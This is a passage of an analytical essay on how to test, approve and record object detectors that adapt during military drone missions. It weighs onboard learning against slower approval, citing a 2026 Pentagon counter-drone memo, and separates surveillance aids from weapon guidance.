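With a bank of models, the test results for each set of weights still apply, but the system that selects between them can also make mistakes. The day-and-night classifier in TTA-DAME, for example, was wrong on 5.5 per cent of frames. Testers therefore need to know how the fog model performs on a clear day and how the clear-day model performs in fog. They can run all the models on the same labelled images, which takes more computing time but no extra labels. They should also include intermediate cases, such as thin mist at dusk, which might make the system switch back and forth.

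Offline adaptation gives people the chance to reject a bad update. Staff train the new version on collected images, run the regression tests, and cryptographically sign the file if it passes. The drone loads only files with a valid signature. The signature proves who approved the weights and that nobody has altered them since, but evidence that the model performs well has to come from the tests. Labelling 59 new trucks in fog would take about five hours at the rate assumed earlier. Finding them may take much longer, so the shortage of test objects is likely to delay updates more than training time does.

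Each release also needs a record of its training images, test results and parent version. The Pentagon introduced a comparable rule for software in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rule covers AI that writes code, not detectors that learn. A similar record for each detector would let investigators find out which weights were on a drone when it made a mistake.

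Bounded onboard adaptation needs a different kind of test because the updating procedure itself needs approval. Each trial is a complete mission in which the detector starts from the approved weights and adapts within its limits. The mission counts as a failure if the detector does clearly worse than a frozen copy at any point. If 59 missions in fog produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of similar missions would fail. At 110 minutes each, those missions take about 108 hours of flight for fog alone. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 missions without a failure, or about 548 hours.

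Resetting the weights between missions makes this calculation possible. If the detector kept its changes from one mission to the next, the sixtieth mission would start from weights that nobody had tested, and each drone in a fleet would have gone through different changes. Even with a reset, the result holds only for missions like those in the test. An opponent who knows how the detector learns can deliberately create conditions that the test did not include.

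### The case against learning in weapons

One argument for barring onboard learning from weapons is that commanders are responsible for the weapons they launch, so they should know roughly how often those weapons misidentify targets. If the weights are fixed, testing can give them that error rate for each known condition. With onboard learning, the version that selects or follows the target may be less than a second old and nobody has measured its error rate, so the commander can rely only on a claim about how the learning procedure usually behaves.

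Changing weights also make a strike harder to investigate. To reconstruct what the detector did, investigators need its weights at the moment of the strike, or the starting weights and every image it learned from. A strike drone usually destroys both its final weights and those images. Sending the weights to a base over the slow link considered earlier would take minutes, and by then they would have changed several hundred times. Without this record, an army could not tell whether a strike on a civilian bus came from a rare error in the approved model or from something the drone had learned ten minutes before.

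The likely benefit is also small. FogTTA gained 1.5 points in a favourable test, and opponents of onboard learning can argue that this does not justify giving up a tested error rate and exposing the model to poisoning. A frozen bank of models or an overnight release would bring much of the same benefit.

### The case against slow approval

Delaying an update can also put people at risk. Suppose 20 enemy trucks a day pass through a foggy valley where a unit depends on drones for warning. The approved detector finds 10 of them, and an updated version would find 18. During a ten-day wait for approval, the unit would miss 80 more trucks than it would with the update, and any of them could lead to an attack. An approval system that counts only the errors of new versions leaves out the harm caused by waiting.

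The Pentagon has accepted this argument for counter-drone systems. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials can also give interim or time-limited approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept slow bureaucracy against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

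Under the memo, services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use case unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The memo does not deal with learning systems, so its effect on them may depend on how officials define "configuration" and "material change". If officials treated new weights as the same configuration, a detector could change substantially without another review. If they treated every new set of weights as a material change, the memo would save no time. A failed regression test would be a better trigger for a new review than the size of the weight change, which is a poor measure of harm.

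Supporters of faster updates can also point out that a frozen detector's error rate still changes when the weather and vehicles differ from those in its tests, so choosing not to update it means relying on outdated evidence. They may add that opponents will not wait. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's targeting doctrine of April 2026 argues that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

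These are strong arguments against approvals that take months, but they mostly support releasing updated models faster from a base. Onboard learning has an advantage only if conditions change during a mission, no stored model fits them and the drone has no usable link. The mission must also last long enough for the detector to learn something useful. Some long reconnaissance flights may meet these conditions, but few strikes may.

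### Surveillance aids and weapon guidance

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, not unarmed platforms. It therefore does not cover a reconnaissance drone that draws boxes around objects for an analyst, but a strike drone that follows a target after an operator has chosen it counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. Hegseth's counter-drone memo similarly exempts passive sensors and other systems that are not weapons from extensive legal review.

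The distinction makes sense when a person has time to check each box against the image or another sensor. It makes less sense for missed objects, which leave no box to check, and as the steps from detection to attack become faster and more automatic. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. On that view, a learning detector on an unarmed drone would need much stricter approval if its boxes went straight to a strike drone.

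Testing is also easier for surveillance. If a drone flies a planned route, its detector has almost no influence on what the camera records. Testers can replay archived video through many versions of the updating procedure and count the errors, so the 59 missions can come from an archive. If a weapon steers towards its own detections, its weights affect what its camera records. If it turns towards a rock, the next frames show more of the rock, and the detector may learn from those too. Recorded video cannot reproduce this loop, so testers need live flights or a simulator that renders fog and vehicles realistically.

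An army could also run two detectors on the same drone. An adapting detector would suggest extra objects for the operator to inspect, but only the approved, frozen detector could guide the weapon. If the adapting detector picked out a truck in fog that the frozen one could not follow, the drone could not attack it automatically. The operator would have to steer by hand, wait for a clearer view or let the truck go.
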